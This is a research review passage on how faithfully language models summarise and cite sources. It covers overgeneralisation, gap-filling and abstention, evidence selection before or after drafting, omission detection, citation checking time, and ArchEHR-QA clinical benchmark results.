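Errors like the one in the migraine example are common in summaries of scientific research. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles to find conclusions that had become broader, such as a result about the patients in a trial becoming a claim about patients in general. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened conclusions in 26 to 73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt, while the Claude models rarely did so. The odds of a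 broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' article summaries as in human experts' summaries of the same articles.

These rates depend on a strict definition of broadening. Changing "the drug reduced attacks" to "the drug reduces attacks" counts, although many readers would hardly notice the difference. The models also date from March 2025 or earlier.

More recent systems still overstate their sources. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) examined conclusions in long reports that agents write from many web pages. For each conclusion, one agent looked for support in the cited documents and another looked for exceptions and counter-evidence. A judge then rated, from 1 to 5, how far the conclusion overstated the evidence. Singha Roy and colleagues treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. Across four sets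 of questions, 23 to 32% of the conclusions from GPT Luna 5.6 and GPT Sol 5.6 scored 3 or more, compared with 45 to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85 to 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

They also report that working with the full documents can reduce the overstatement. That would favour a writer with access to the source over one that works from snippets. But Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and still had some of the best scores, so access to the full text can't be the main difference between systems.

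### When the extract is too thin

Models tend to fill gaps in their source material unless told not to. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave two small models reference material that covered only some parts of a three-part question. For the parts it didn't cover, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim 71% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B did so 90% of the time. Telling the models to answer only from the material and to point out anything it didn't cover reduced these rates to 0% and 6%, respectively. The only visible drawback was that Llama then withheld answers to 7% of the parts it could have answered.

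The models still dropped qualifications. Told that most programmes require a score of 6.5, a model would answer that the required score is 6.5. A stronger judge found an added or strengthened claim of this sort in 17% of Haiku's answers to covered parts and 19% of Llama's, even with the instruction. The original judge, which was Haiku itself, found 2% and 8%. The pilot had 30 cases, all written by one person, but it suggests that gap-filling is much easier to prevent than overstatement.

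Larger studies of question answering are less encouraging. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer, even if that answer is wrong. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which applied this definition with 93% accuracy on 115 examples labelled by people, to sort the questions in three standard datasets. When the context was insufficient, models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained.

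Supplying retrieved passages also made models abstain less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without them and on 18.6% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is appropriate, since the passages made many questions answerable. But the mere presence of text may also make a model more likely to answer.

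Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would lose many correct answers, because models answered 35 to 62% of those questions correctly by guessing, combining fragments or relying on memory. These answers count as successes in question answering, but in a summary they would be hallucinations that happen to be true. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide when it should answer, which raised the share of correct answers among those it gave by 2 to 10%. Training models to say "I don't know" worked less well, and the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

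Newer models still often answer when they lack the information they need. According to *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), frontier models abstained on only 18.6 to 41.4% of questions that lacked essential information. Some detected that information was missing but gave a definite answer anyway. Models can also abstain when they have enough information. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a large Qwen3 model declined 12% of such tasks.

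Mohammadi's instruction may have worked so well because the question listed the parts that were missing from the material, which made the gaps obvious. Abstention is harder when the text looks complete. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on passages where a plausible wrong answer replaced the right one, and found that telling them to abstain didn't protect them. The migraine extract is misleading in much the same way. It answers whether the drug works, so a writer told to abstain when information is missing would see no reason to.

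Most of this research uses questions, while a summary prompt usually doesn't require any particular fact, so gap-filling should be less common in free summaries. It is probably more common when the summary has to follow a template and the extract has nothing for one of the headings, such as allergies in a discharge letter.

### Changing what the writer receives

Larger extracts can help with missed sentences and thin extracts, but the benefit soon levels off. When Joren and colleagues increased the context from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, the share of questions with sufficient context rose modestly, but a further increase to 10,000 made almost no difference. Larger extracts also include more irrelevant text, though a little of it may do little harm. In the study of misleading passages, replacing two of five useful passages with similar ones that lacked the answer lowered accuracy from 56.9% to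 54.9% on the questions the models answered. The harm can be much greater when the useful passages are a small part of a full article, as the experiment on statistical evidence in the previous section showed.

Adding the sentences on either side of each selected sentence should help with lost qualifications and unexplained pronouns. It would have corrected the migraine summary, since B and D are next to C. There seems to be no direct test of this in a two-stage pipeline. Systems that take the first three sentences of an article have a low error rate, which is indirect evidence for this, but those sentences also have little earlier text to depend on.

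A program could save space by adding a neighbour only where a sentence seems to need one. *Extractive is not Faithful* includes an automatic test that looks for words such as "but" whose context is missing, and the test's results had a correlation of 0.61 with human labels for incomplete discourse. Sentence C has no such word, so a test of this kind would miss it, and omissions that leave a self-contained sentence may be the most dangerous.

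Rewriting sentences so that they stand alone deals with pronouns more directly. In the same study, software flagged 32 references as incorrect, and 28 of them were. A simple program tried to replace each of these 28 with the first mention of the right person or thing, and fixed 16. Because the software had missed more than half of the incorrect references that people had marked, the program fixed only about a quarter of the total. A current language model would probably do better, but the extract would no longer consist of source text, and the model could introduce errors. Lee and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that letting a model edit its summaries tended to break the context they were trying to preserve.

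A simpler fix is to ask the model to include qualifications. Instead of requesting only the most important facts, Lee and colleagues asked for the facts together with the caveats and comparisons needed to interpret them. For the filings, changed verdicts fell from 31.5% to 21.2%, with summaries of about the same length. This removed about two fifths of the excess over the rate for simple rereading. The gain on earnings calls was smaller, from 24.9% to 22.1%, because those summaries had lost less context under the original request. Developers could give a selector the same instruction, but the experiment tested only models that read the source and wrote the summary themselves.

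The instruction has to specify which details the model must keep, which a general request for accuracy doesn't do. Peters and Chin-Yee also tried asking models to avoid inaccuracies, and the summaries became more likely to overgeneralise. With ChatGPT-4o, for example, the share of medical summaries with broad conclusions exceeded the share of original abstracts with them by 60 percentage points, up from 45.

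A writer limited to the extract could also be allowed to retrieve more of the source when the extract is insufficient. *MuninAI* (2026), a research assistant that runs on small local models, does this by alternating between searching and reading. Its reading agent must quote a supporting sentence before it answers, or else abstain. In a summarisation pipeline, retrieving more text should help with obvious gaps and with references such as "because of it". It wouldn't help with the age restriction, because nothing in the extract would show that it was missing. The effect on summaries has yet to be measured.

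### Checking the result against the full source

Comparing the finished summary with its source seems the most general repair, because all four errors leave some trace in the difference between them, but language models are poor at noticing what is absent. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using clinical notes based on transcripts of consultations. They removed a known fact from some notes and added or altered one in others, then asked LLM judges to score each flawed note and its correct version.

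Eight judge designs gave the flawed note the lower score 79 to 94% of the time when it contained added or altered content, but only 50 to 63% of the time when it left something out. Guessing would give 50%. Different wording, repeated votes and automatic prompt optimisation didn't make the standard form of judge a usable detector.

Fox and colleagues got better results when they had a model list the facts in the transcript and check whether the note contained each one, rather than asking it whether anything was missing. A pipeline built this way flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt with the same procedure caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms, so even the single prompt missed nearly two thirds of the incomplete notes. Both methods failed when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note, which is perhaps the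 least harmful case.

*OmitEHR* (2026) narrows the list to facts that matter. It learns from past summaries which sentences in a patient's record clinicians tend to include, ranks the sentences in a new record on that basis, and flags the top ones that the summary doesn't cover. If this selector misses a sentence, it can't make the summary worse, because the summary has already been written from the whole record.

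Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, avoid asking a judge at all. They change one fact in the source, such as "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measure how much less probable the summary becomes:

change = ℓ(summary | original source) − ℓ(summary | altered source)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. Altering a fact in the source should make the summary less probable if the summary includes that fact, and should have little effect if it doesn't. On 80 pairs of meeting summaries, 24 of which tested a dropped qualification, the method ranked an incomplete summary as more suspect than a complete one 76 to 83% of the time, depending on the model. The best method that used only the text did so 64% of the time. However, rewording the source without changing its meaning also affects the probability, and correcting for this lowered the first method's result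 to 59 to 62%. The method also requires someone to choose which facts to test.

Checks for misleading omissions can also be too strict. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) describes a checklist for judging summaries of conversations. One revision added a question about whether a summary leaves out information "whose absence makes something it does state misleading", which describes the migraine error exactly. That question and two other new ones lowered the pass rate for consistent summaries from 78.4% to 54.9%. Some of those rejections may have been right, since human raters often pass summaries with local errors. But if a developer sends every rejected summary to a person for review, that person would have about twice as many consistent summaries to read.

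A check against the extract can also make the opposite mistake, penalising a model for admitting to gaps. Mohammadi tried RAGAS, a common measure of whether the supplied text supports an answer, on 20 responses. It marked down all of them, including the five Mohammadi had judged clean, because it counts statements such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported.

### Drafting first and selecting afterwards

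Another way to keep selection errors from affecting the writing is to write first and select afterwards. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, have a model write 12 drafts from the full source, split them into sentences and choose the best three. Since the model reads the whole source before it writes, no selection step can remove a qualification before the model sees it.

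Each draft sentence i gets a score uᵢ, which combines its relevance to the source with the probability, according to MiniCheck, that the source supports it. Rᵢⱼ measures how much sentences i and j overlap. One version of the selector chooses the set that maximises

Σ uᵢzᵢ − α Σ Rᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ

where zᵢ is 1 for a chosen sentence and 0 otherwise, the second sum runs over pairs, and α sets the penalty for repetition. The main results use a related formula that also rewards good, varied sentences. The program then puts the chosen sentences in the order of the source passages they most resemble, with no further rewriting.

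| Articles and model | MiniCheck, direct | MiniCheck, selected | AlignScore, direct | AlignScore, selected | ROUGE-1, direct | ROUGE-1, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail, BART | 94.96 | 97.73 | 91.55 | 94.63 | 44.09 | 39.18 |
| CNN and Daily Mail, Llama 3.1 8B | 76.00 | 87.56 | 75.08 | 79.56 | 38.98 | 26.40 |
| Sets of news articles, PRIMERA | 63.06 | 85.38 | 53.30 | 71.27 | 41.10 | 36.69 |
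| Sets of news articles, Llama 3.1 8B | 60.46 | 83.15 | 59.04 | 72.56 | 38.84 | 32.24 |

The rise in MiniCheck scores means little by itself, because MiniCheck helped choose the sentences. AlignScore, which was not used in the selection, also rose in all four rows, though by less than MiniCheck in three of them. Part of the gain may come from length, since the selected summaries had three sentences while the direct ones followed each model's default settings.

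In 100 blind comparisons on CNN and Daily Mail articles, human raters preferred the selected summary 61 times and the direct one 26 times. They also rated the selected summary higher for consistency with the source, at 4.47 against 4.03 out of 5, and slightly lower for coherence. Only one person judged each pair, and nobody rated completeness, on which extracting first did worst with human raters elsewhere. The drop in ROUGE-1, by 12.6 points in one case, suggests that the selected summaries may have lost content too.

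Selecting from drafts can also restore the lost qualification. If one draft says that the drug halved attacks in patients under 40, the selector can choose that sentence, restriction included. If the drafts put the result and the restriction in separate sentences, nothing in the formula keeps them together. The two sentences would probably share several words, so the penalty for repetition would make the selector less likely to choose both. If none of the 12 drafts mentions the liver damage, the selector can't include it.

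## Does selecting first make a summary easier to check?

Selecting first makes individual sentences quicker to check, because each one can come with a short citation. In a timed comparison on news summaries, it cut checking time by about half. But it doesn't make omissions easier to notice, and the time saved only matters if readers check citations, which many don't seem to do.

### Where the citation comes from

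The summary of the invented blood pressure trial ended with the claim that dizziness was three times as common on the drug and led nine people to stop taking it. The evidence is in sentences 7 and 8 of the report, and how a system comes to cite them depends on its design.

Slobodkin and colleagues get the citation from the planning step. Each summary sentence already has its own group of source spans, here sentences 7 and 8, so the program can cite that group without searching further. They proposed this approach in March 2024 because most systems cited whole documents or paragraphs, which left readers to find the relevant line themselves.

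In ALCE, a prompting method from 2023, the model writes the citations along with the text. Its instructions are to give a bracketed source number with every factual claim and to cite no more sources than the claim needs. Because the model generates these numbers like any other text, it can leave one out, give the wrong one or give far too many. In one printed example, an ALCE answer has 20 citations after a single sentence.

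A system can also look for citations after writing the text. Slobodkin and colleagues tested a version that writes questions about each sentence, finds four-sentence passages of the source relevant to those questions, and keeps the passages that confirm or contradict the sentence.

They compared these methods using Gemini, both for summarising sets of news articles and for answering questions from several documents. The support score below is the percentage of sentences that an entailment model judged to follow from their citations.

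| Method | Summaries: support | Summaries: cited tokens per sentence | Answers: support | Answers: cited tokens per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations written with the text (ALCE) | 88.7 | 844 | 49.8 | 2,153 |
| Citations found afterwards | 67.8 | 138 | 50.2 | 149 |
| Selecting first, writing one sentence at a time | 79.5 | 93 | 78.7 | 65 |
| Selecting first, planning and writing in one call | 72.8 | 75 | 89.3 | 48 |

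Selecting evidence first beat searching for it afterwards on both tasks, and its citations were shorter. The comparison with ALCE is less clear because ALCE cited whole documents here. A whole document is more likely than a couple of sentences to contain support for a claim, which probably explains ALCE's lead on summaries.

ALCE scored low on answers partly because it left 27% of the sentences without a citation. The entailment model probably also performed poorly on citations of 2,000 tokens. *GenerationPrograms* uses GPT-4o for long sources because of the entailment model's input limit. Human annotators, who could read the documents, judged 87.6% of ALCE's answer sentences to be fully supported.

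### How much faster is checking?

Slobodkin and colleagues also timed the annotators as they judged whether the citations fully supported the text. They tested the version that plans and writes in one call.

| Task | Method | Seconds to check | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | ALCE | 47 | 89.3% |
| Summaries | Selecting first | 22 | 79.9% |
| Answers | ALCE | 59 | 87.6% |
| Answers | Selecting first | 35 | 94.4% |

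Much of the time saved must come from the shorter citations, which were 11 times shorter than ALCE's for summaries and 45 times shorter for answers. An inline method that cited single sentences would presumably save time too, but the experiment didn't include one. The support figures are also somewhat uncertain, because three annotators who judged the same 101 sentences reached only fair agreement, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.37 (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

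Slobodkin and colleagues looked more closely at 109 sentences that annotators had judged unsupported. About 42% were partially supported, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the selected span or an adjacent one. In one case the summary names Obama, while the cited text says only "the president". The writer in this version is guided, so it can pick up details from the surrounding text. Such a sentence is faithful to the source even though its citation is incomplete, and a reader with the document open would soon find the missing details.

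The other 60 or so sentences are more worrying because they didn't have even partial support. Extending every citation to the full source sentence raised the automatic support score for summaries only from 72.8 to 75.0, so wider citations would not fix most of the failures.

Checking time also depends on how freely the writer rewords the evidence. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, had GPT-4 answer questions with word-for-word quotations, then rewrite each answer with increasing freedom. GPT-4 rewrote the answers without access to the sources, which makes it a restricted writer. People took over 40% longer to check a paraphrase than the quotations. They took up to three times as long when GPT-4 answered without sources and a search tool found citations afterwards. Each sentence in those answers also had an average of 3.1 citations to check,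 compared with 1.2 for the quotations.

One of the questions was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer gives four quotations about the films and their directors and leaves the reader to work it out. A condensed version answers no and gives the two nationalities. Raters generally found the freer answers more useful, but to check this one a reader has to combine three sources. Copying made the faithfulness gains in earlier comparisons hard to interpret, but it is an advantage when someone has to verify the result.

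### Writing each sentence as a small program

*GenerationPrograms*, published in June 2025, ties each sentence more tightly to its evidence. GPT-4o reads the numbered source sentences and, instead of writing the answer, writes a line of code for each sentence it wants. For the sentence about dizziness, the line might be:

fusion(S7, S8, instruction="Combine the rate of dizziness with its consequence")

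The main operations are paraphrase (rewording a sentence), compression (shortening one) and fusion (merging several). Separate model calls carry them out, each receiving only the instruction and the sentences named in the code. Only the planner receives the whole source, although it could in principle pass on other facts through the instruction. The program then cites every source sentence that went into the result.

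The main tests used ASQA, which has 948 factual questions with short Wikipedia passages, and LFQA, which has 45 questions with much longer documents. Attribution F1 combines precision, which measures whether each citation supports its sentence, with recall, which measures whether a sentence's citations support all of it. The table shows the results for citations to whole documents and for tests where a model first filtered each document by extracting sentences, writing an abstractive summary, or extracting and then rewriting.

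| Filter | Method | ASQA: attribution F1 | ASQA: correctness | LFQA: attribution F1 | LFQA: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ALCE | 62.7 | 44.0 | 55.4 | 39.4 |
| None | Programs | 87.1 | 41.0 | 94.4 | 32.3 |
| Extractive | ALCE | 66.4 | 43.0 | 58.3 | 42.0 |
| Extractive | Programs | 87.2 | 39.3 | 87.7 | 38.4 |
| Abstractive | ALCE | 60.7 | 43.6 | 52.3 | 38.8 |
| Abstractive | Programs | 77.2 | 38.8 | 81.2 | 36.1 |
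| Extract, then generate | ALCE | 64.0 | 44.0 | 55.7 | 40.2 |
| Extract, then generate | Programs | 82.8 | 39.6 | 88.1 | 39.2 |

Without a filter, programs raised attribution F1 by 24 points on ASQA and 39 on LFQA. On summaries of news articles, attribution F1 rose from 63.8 to 94.4, with almost no change in ROUGE-L. Much of the gap comes from missing citations. ALCE left 40% of its LFQA sentences uncited, whereas a program can't produce a sentence without a citation. The citations ALCE did give were mostly sound, with a precision of 88.2 on LFQA, compared with 99.2 for programs.

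The fall in correctness on LFQA, from 39.4 to 32.3, probably reflects wording more than content, because the score measures ROUGE-L overlap with a reference answer. In a version of the test with sentence-level citations, the gap in ROUGE-L was even larger, but an LLM judge scored the two methods almost equally for correctness (87.5 for ALCE and 86.7 for programs). Two people compared 25 pairs of answers with the references and rated the programs' answers higher, at 4.3 out of 5 against 3.8. Wording is a less likely explanation for the three-point fall on ASQA, because that score depends on whether the answer contains the expected facts.

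Extractive filtering of the documents improved ALCE's citations by three or four points. It had no effect on the programs' citations on ASQA and made them worse on LFQA, though it recovered most of the lost ROUGE-L there. Abstractive filtering was worse for citations with both methods. When programs had to cite exact sentences instead of documents, extractive filtering lowered attribution F1 by 12 points on ASQA and by 17 or 18 on LFQA and the news summaries. A system that already selects its evidence sentence by sentence seems to gain little from filtering the documents first.

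### Was the cited source the one the model used?

A source can support a sentence even if the model didn't use it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, answers from that, and cites a document that happens to contain the same fact. This may not matter to someone who only wants to confirm the fact. It matters more to a developer who is tracing an error, or who wants to know whether the model would have followed the document if it had given a different answer.

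Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model can be led to cite the wrong source. They had a small Qwen model answer questions with citations, then copied four words of an answer into a passage that the model hadn't cited and asked again. In one case, the model had cited an article about Heath Ledger for the fact that he played the Joker. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available.

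Citations moved to the altered passage in 2.9 to 14.8% of cases, depending on the dataset. Khan and Bhuyan count all of these cases as unfaithful, which is a little harsh, since the added words give the altered passage some connection to the answer. They also tested three search agents trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers, and the training did not make the citations more reliable.

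Selecting first narrows down where a summary sentence could have come from. If a restricted writer receives only sentences 7 and 8, anything it takes directly from the source must come from them, but it may also write from memory or ignore one of the two. A guided writer, like the one in the timed comparison, could also have used unmarked text. Finding out which sentences a writer used requires an experiment like ContextCite's, which removes source sentences and measures the effect.

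### What a correct citation doesn't show

Someone who checked every citation in the migraine summary from the previous section would find nothing wrong, because none of them would lead to the age restriction or the liver damage. Short citations are a disadvantage here because they show only the cited sentence, whereas a reader searching the whole report for the main result might notice the age restriction on the way. Highlighting the cited sentence within the document should keep much of the time saving while leaving the surrounding sentences visible.

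There is some evidence that people overlook things when they work from excerpts. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which people worked faster with retrieved passages than with the full text but missed more key information. In the paper's own experiment, 162 people judged answers that a model had supposedly extracted from three science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Each person could consult either the full article, three paragraphs retrieved from it, or an explanation written by the same model.

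| Evidence | Seconds per answer | Correct judgements | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% |

The paragraphs saved more than a quarter of the time without a significant loss of accuracy. The explanations saved even more, but people who relied on them accepted far too many wrong answers. This is a good reason to show readers the source's sentences instead of a model's account of them. But the participants only judged the answers they were given, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have noticed an omission.

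Marking the evidence can also make people less critical. In *HoT* (2025), Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues asked 63 students to judge a model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Some saw coloured highlights that linked the answer to facts in the question. These students took an average of 47 seconds, compared with 62 without highlights, and recognised correct answers slightly more often. But they caught only 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% without highlights. Participants in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) said quotations made ChatGPT's explanations convincing, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong.

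Given these results, some of the time saved by selecting first might come from less careful checking. Slobodkin and colleagues measured how quickly annotators reached a verdict, but didn't plant errors to see how many the annotators would catch.

The participants in these experiments were there to check answers, but other readers may not check them. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, recorded how 12 undergraduates used the references in nine chat systems. ChatGPT had the highest rates of hovering over references (about 22%) and clicking on them (about 12%). The study is tiny, but the researchers had asked the students to judge whether the answers were accurate, so people reading for their own purposes might check even less. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers also said they didn't thoroughly check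 the references in papers they reviewed.

Citations may reassure people who never open them. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people were more confident in their answers when an AI response came with sources. Checking the sources helped them judge when to rely on the response, but some still relied on it when they shouldn't have.

Software can do some of the checking that readers skip, and selecting first makes this faster. With *GenerationPrograms*, a checker can compare the result of each operation with the few sentences that went into it, and the system can redo only the failures. On LFQA, 4.5% of the operations needed redoing. This added 1.8 seconds per answer and raised attribution F1 for sentence-level citations from 82.8 to 85.5. For ALCE, the equivalent was to generate five complete answers and keep the best, which increased the time from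 3.7 to 30 seconds and raised attribution F1 from 54.0 to 69.3. Like any check against the extract, this one would miss omissions and lost qualifications.

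## What do clinical tasks with marked evidence show?

Language models still struggle to find the right evidence in clinical tasks where experts have marked the relevant sentences, even in a note of about 25 sentences. These tasks give little support for selecting evidence first. When the organisers compared designs, answers written from preselected sentences scored lowest on evidence, though the selector was weak. Drafting an answer before choosing the evidence looks promising, but no published test separates its effect from those of voting and model choice.

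### What the experts marked

The tasks belong to ArchEHR-QA, a competition that ran in 2025 and 2026. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient’s Information Needs related to Clinical Course* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2026) describes its data. Each case starts with a question someone posted on a public health forum about a hospital stay. The organisers paired the question with an anonymised discharge summary that could answer it, changing small details of the post where the two didn't match. They and a clinician then reworded the question in about ten words and labelled every sentence of the summary as essential, supplementary or not relevant. Finally, a clinician wrote an answer of about 75 words that cites sentences by number.

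In one case, someone asks why surgeons operated on their father's aortic aneurysm. Sentences 1 and 2 of the note are essential because they report that the aneurysm had ruptured and that surgeons repaired it with a tube graft. Sentence 3, which mentions two cardiac arrests, is supplementary. The other sentences, about drains, wound care and a second operation, are not relevant.

When a clinical dataset marks the evidence, researchers can score the selector on its own. They can also give the writer a perfect extract and see what it does with it. Unlike an oracle extract, this one doesn't depend on word overlap with a reference. Ordinary summarisation data lack evidence labels, so it is hard to tell whether the selector or the writer dropped a fact.

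The labels are open to dispute. Reviewing clinicians agreed with 77.1% of the first set, and a second reviewer agreed with 84.7% of the clinicians' versions. In both rounds, reviewers most often changed labels from essential to supplementary, and the main score depends on that distinction.

The guidelines printed with Soni and Demner-Fushman's (2025) preprint required answers to cite every essential sentence in the note and add nothing that the note doesn't state. Even the reference answers don't always follow the second rule. The clinician's answer about the aneurysm explains that a patient with a rupture will die without immediate repair, which is medically sound but isn't in the excerpt.

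### What the scores measure

In 2025, each system's overall score was the mean of two scores, "factuality" and "relevance". Factuality was the F1 score of the system's citations, with the essential sentences as the correct answers. Relevance was the average of six measures of similarity to a reference text, including ROUGE, BERTScore, AlignScore and MEDCON, which compares medical concepts.

Despite its name, the factuality score doesn't measure faithfulness, since an answer can cite the right sentences and still misreport them. Soni and Demner-Fushman reviewed the answer with the best factuality score from one of their systems, and it stated that a chest x-ray had shown low oxygen levels, when low oxygen had actually led the doctors to order the x-ray.

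The score also has a high floor. About 26% of the sentences in the excerpts are essential, so a system that cited every sentence would have a precision of 0.26 and a recall of 1, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.26 × 1 ÷ (0.26 + 1) ≈ 0.41

CL4Health's call for participants, *ArchEHR-QA 2026 (pronounced “Archer”)*, lists four subtasks for the 2026 round, each scored on its own leaderboard: rewording the question, selecting the smallest set of sentences that supports an answer, writing the answer, and matching each sentence of a finished answer to its evidence. But the writing subtask didn't supply the correct evidence, so a poor answer could still come from either selecting the evidence or writing the answer.

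### Three orders of work

Soni and Demner-Fushman tested three open models on 100 cases, varying the order of the steps. In the "together" design, the model reads the whole excerpt and writes the answer with its citations in one pass. In "answer first", it writes the answer and adds citations in a second step. In "evidence first", a small embedding model picks the sentences most similar to the question, and a restricted writer receives only those. They also tried copying the most similar sentences up to the word limit, without a writer. The relevance scores and AlignScore below compare each answer with the clinician's.

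| Order | Model | Citation precision | Citation recall | Factuality (F1) | Relevance | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together | Llama 3.3 70B | 65.3 | 32.8 | 43.7 | 32.6 | 47.0 |
| | Llama 4 | 62.4 | 41.8 | 50.0 | 31.9 | 35.6 |
| | Mixtral 8x22B | 58.2 | 33.3 | 42.4 | 33.2 | 38.3 |
| Answer first | Llama 3.3 70B | 59.5 | 39.8 | 47.7 | 33.0 | 41.5 |
| | Llama 4 | 56.9 | 47.6 | 51.8 | 32.7 | 36.0 |
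| | Mixtral 8x22B | 49.7 | 45.9 | 47.7 | 33.8 | 35.8 |
| Evidence first | Llama 3.3 70B | 67.3 | 29.0 | 40.6 | 30.5 | 43.6 |
| | Llama 4 | 59.2 | 32.8 | 42.2 | 30.0 | 37.4 |
| | Mixtral 8x22B | 61.5 | 32.1 | 42.2 | 33.0 | 39.8 |
| Copying only | None | 59.0 | 38.0 | 46.2 | 30.3 | 34.0 |

Evidence first had the lowest factuality with every model, close to the score for citing everything. Soni and Demner-Fushman conclude that restricting the evidence creates a bottleneck. That is true of this selector, but it ranks by similarity to the question, which is about the simplest method available. A better selector might well reverse the result.

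Some of the loss also seems to have happened after selection. Copying used the same kind of filter and reached a recall of 38.0%, so the filter probably passed on at least that share of the essential sentences. Yet the models cited only 29.0 to 32.8% of the essential sentences.

Answering first and citing afterwards did best on factuality because the models cited more sentences when citing was a separate step. Recall was 6 to 13 points higher than in the single pass, and precision was 5 to 9 points lower. The answers themselves hardly changed, with relevance rising by less than one point.

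AlignScore is the only one of these measures designed to detect factual inconsistency, and evidence first scored 1.4 to 4.0 points higher on it than answer first with all three models. When Soni and Demner-Fushman used the essential sentences as the reference instead, evidence first scored higher with two models and lower with the third. These results weakly suggest that a model restricted to extracted evidence adds less of its own material, as do the small faithfulness gains in the summarisation studies.

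### Selecting first with better selectors

Most of the 29 teams in 2025 still chose to select sentences before writing. In *UTSA-NLP at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, Shields-Menard, Reimers and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 8B to label each sentence 20 times, with 30 labelled examples in the prompt. The model labels most sentences irrelevant, so the system counts a sentence as essential if as few as two of the 20 runs do, and as supplementary if one does. If the selected sentences already fit within 75 words, the system returns them unchanged. Otherwise, a 70B version of the same model writes the answer from those sentences alone.

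The table shows results on the 20 development cases, including two runs in which the writer received the experts' own selection.

| What the writer received | Citation precision | Citation recall | Factuality (F1) | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences labelled essential or supplementary | 41.6 | 71.7 | 52.7 | 32.1 |
| Sentences labelled essential | 48.8 | 44.2 | 46.4 | 25.9 |
| As in the first row, without the low threshold | 49.3 | 26.1 | 34.1 | 24.5 |
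| As in the first row, with neither threshold nor repeated runs | 43.8 | 23.2 | 30.3 | 22.3 |
| Experts' essential sentences | 100 | 100 | 100 | 49.2 |
| Experts' essential and supplementary sentences | 73.0 | 100 | 84.4 | 39.4 |

The low threshold accounted for most of the improvement, nearly tripling recall while modestly reducing precision. (The paper's text swaps the scores of the two runs without the low threshold, but both are far below the full system's.) Passing on the sentences labelled supplementary also helped, because the selector often gave that label to essential ones. Both results support selecting generously when the writer is restricted.

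A factuality of 52.7 is a modest result, because Chouhan and Gertz report that keeping every sentence already gives an F1 of 0.49 on the same development set.

Shields-Menard and colleagues see the scores with the experts' selection as evidence that there is much to gain from better selectors. There surely is, but the answers would improve less than the relevance score of 49.2 suggests. The 2025 scoring compared answers with the essential sentences themselves, so the model writing the answers had the reference text as input and sometimes returned it word for word. When it was also given the supplementary sentences, which the experts thought useful, relevance dropped by ten points.

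On the 100 test cases, the pipeline with the 8B selector beat versions that used the 70B model for both steps on almost every measure. The 70B model was compressed, and Shields-Menard and colleagues point out that they didn't control for compression or sensitivity to the prompt format, so the result doesn't show that small models select better.

Their selector also evaluated each sentence without its neighbours and seemed to rely on shared words. For a question about why doctors had chosen a procedure over medication, it marked two sentences as essential because they contained the procedure's acronym, though neither gave a reason. For a question about oxygen flow, it rejected a sentence about hypoxia and respiratory failure.

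Chouhan and Gertz, whose rules for choosing the number of sentences appeared earlier, also ran complete pipelines with Llama 3.3 70B as a restricted writer. In the table, the "surprise" rule sets its cutoff by modelling how extreme the top similarity scores are, and "autocut*" stops where the scores drop sharply.

| Sentences given to the writer | Selection recall | Citation recall in the answer | Overall score |
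|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Top 20 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Top 15 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Top 10 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Elbow | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Surprise | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Autocut* | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.27 |

The writing model cited about a quarter of the essential sentences whether it received all of them or only two thirds, so most of the loss here came after selection. Selection mattered only when it was very poor. A short answer has little room for more evidence, and a model told to cite may cite one source where the experts marked three.

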